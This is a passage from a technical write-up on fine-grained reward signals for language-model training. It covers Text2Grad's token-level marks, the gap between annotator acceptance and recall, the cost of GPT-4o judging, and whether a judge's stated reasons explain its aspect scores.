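| Summaries (overlap with human-written ones, ROUGE-L) | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
| Code (programs that pass the tests, average) | 62.5% | 59.2% | 66.1% |
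| Open questions (AlpacaEval 2) | 32.4% | 28.6% | 34.7% |

The full method did best on all three tasks, but GPT-4o's knowledge may again explain part of the lead over PPO. The summary dataset allows a partial check because it includes feedback written by people. Token rewards based on this human feedback scored 0.286, close to GPT-4o's 0.291 and still above PPO, so the gain on summaries doesn't seem to depend on GPT-4o. The score fell to 0.196 when labels were denser, covering about 70% of tokens, including many function words.

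### Accepting a span and finding one

For each task, Wang and colleagues also had three annotators review 100 responses, along with the reward model's critique and the phrases it marked, and judge whether the phrases were correct and followed from the critique. The table shows their answers alongside a stricter test, which compares the tokens the reward model marked as poor with those GPT-4o marked.

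| | Code | Summaries | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators accepted the marks | 94% | 86% | 82% |
| Tokens marked poor that GPT-4o had also marked | 84% | 58% | 46% |
| GPT-4o's poor tokens that the reward model found | 71% | 43% | 22% |

On open questions, people accepted the marks 82% of the time, though the reward model missed almost four fifths of the tokens GPT-4o marked as poor. GPT-4o marked 812 phrases as poor. The reward model marked 528, and 167 of those matched GPT-4o's exactly.

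Both sets of figures can be right, because accepting a mark is much easier than finding it. Suppose a response has four real faults and each reader marks one at random. They would all accept each other's marks, but two readers would choose the same fault only a quarter of the time. Readers who check a mark aren't asked what it missed, so overlooked faults don't lower the acceptance rate. The mark's exact boundaries hardly matter either, since "Sydney", "is Sydney" and the whole sentence would all seem reasonable. The critique also helps, because someone who doesn't know Australia's capital won't find the mistake alone but may accept the mark after reading that the city is wrong.

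Human annotators also accept labels they didn't choose themselves. In *VariErr NLI*, their independent labels often differed, but they accepted most of their colleagues' labels after seeing the reasons. The 86% acceptance rate therefore shows that most of the reward model's marks are defensible, but not that the model did better than StepFun's annotators, whose agreement was measured when they searched independently. To measure how well the model locates faults, annotators would have to mark the same responses without seeing the phrases it marked.

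Wang and colleagues argue that missed tokens matter less than wrong marks, because a reward with the wrong sign corrupts training while a missing one only makes the signal sparser. That is a fair reason to accept low recall. But on open questions, GPT-4o hadn't flagged more than half of the tokens marked poor, so the marks weren't especially precise. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, since GPT-4o's choice is only one of several reasonable ones. Missed tokens still matter, because if the reward model doesn't mark "Sydney" as poor, the word gets a reward of 0, which doesn't discourage it.

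### What the judgments cost

Wang and colleagues paid between 0.16 and 0.36 cents per response for GPT-4o's critiques and marks, for a total of $73 for about 25,000 responses. Training steps took 9% to 11% longer than with ordinary PPO because the reward model had to write a critique each time.

Scoring for HelpSteer-2D should cost more, since each pair needs five prompts and each prompt requires a comment on every sentence. Assuming ten sentences per response, 30 tokens per comment and the same prices, scoring would cost roughly 7 cents per pair, or about ten times as much per response as in *Text2Grad*. That is still a small fraction of what human error marking cost for QA-Feedback.

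A trained scorer can reduce the cost further. Li and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model to imitate GPT-4o's scores. It matched 87.0% of them for correctness, but only 74.5% for helpfulness and 71.5% for clarity. Even so, after three rounds of training on its own responses with the 72-billion-parameter model as judge, Qwen2-7B scored 30.7% on Arena-Hard, about the same as when it was trained with GPT-4o's scores.

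### What a named aspect tells a reader

With the paper's weights, a sentence that scores 0 for correctness and 4 for everything else has a combined score of 2.4. So does a true sentence that scores 0 for both helpfulness and completeness. The policy therefore receives the same weight for these two sentences, though one is false and the other is irrelevant. A developer with the five separate scores can tell them apart, and can remove false sentences from the chosen responses or look for subjects the model often gets wrong. The developer couldn't do this with only an attention weight or a token probability for each sentence.

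Developers can also adjust the weight given to each named aspect. Li and colleagues trained two models with the same aspect weights, except that one had 0.1 more on clarity and the other 0.1 more on completeness. In the two examples they print, the model with more weight on clarity answers more briefly, and the other answers in more detail.

All this assumes that the stated reason produced the score. GPT-4o may call the Sydney sentence false because it learned the capital in training, or because the other response in the prompt names Canberra and sounds more confident. The comment "wrong city" would be the same in both cases, but in the second the judge would make a mistake whenever the more confident response was wrong. Separate prompts for the five aspects don't rule out a shared bias, since the same model reads the same two responses each time and a good general impression of a response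 could raise all its scores.

In *Text2Grad*, having GPT-4o reason before it marked the phrases raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 6 points, so the reasoning must have changed the marks. This doesn't show that any particular reason led to any particular mark. A developer can test individual cases by correcting only the fault given in the judge's reason and getting new scores without showing the judge the other response. If "Canberra" replaces "Sydney", correctness should rise and clarity should stay the same. If correctness stays low, the wrong city wasn't what lowered the score. If clarity rises too, the judge is probably using its overall impression to score all five criteria.
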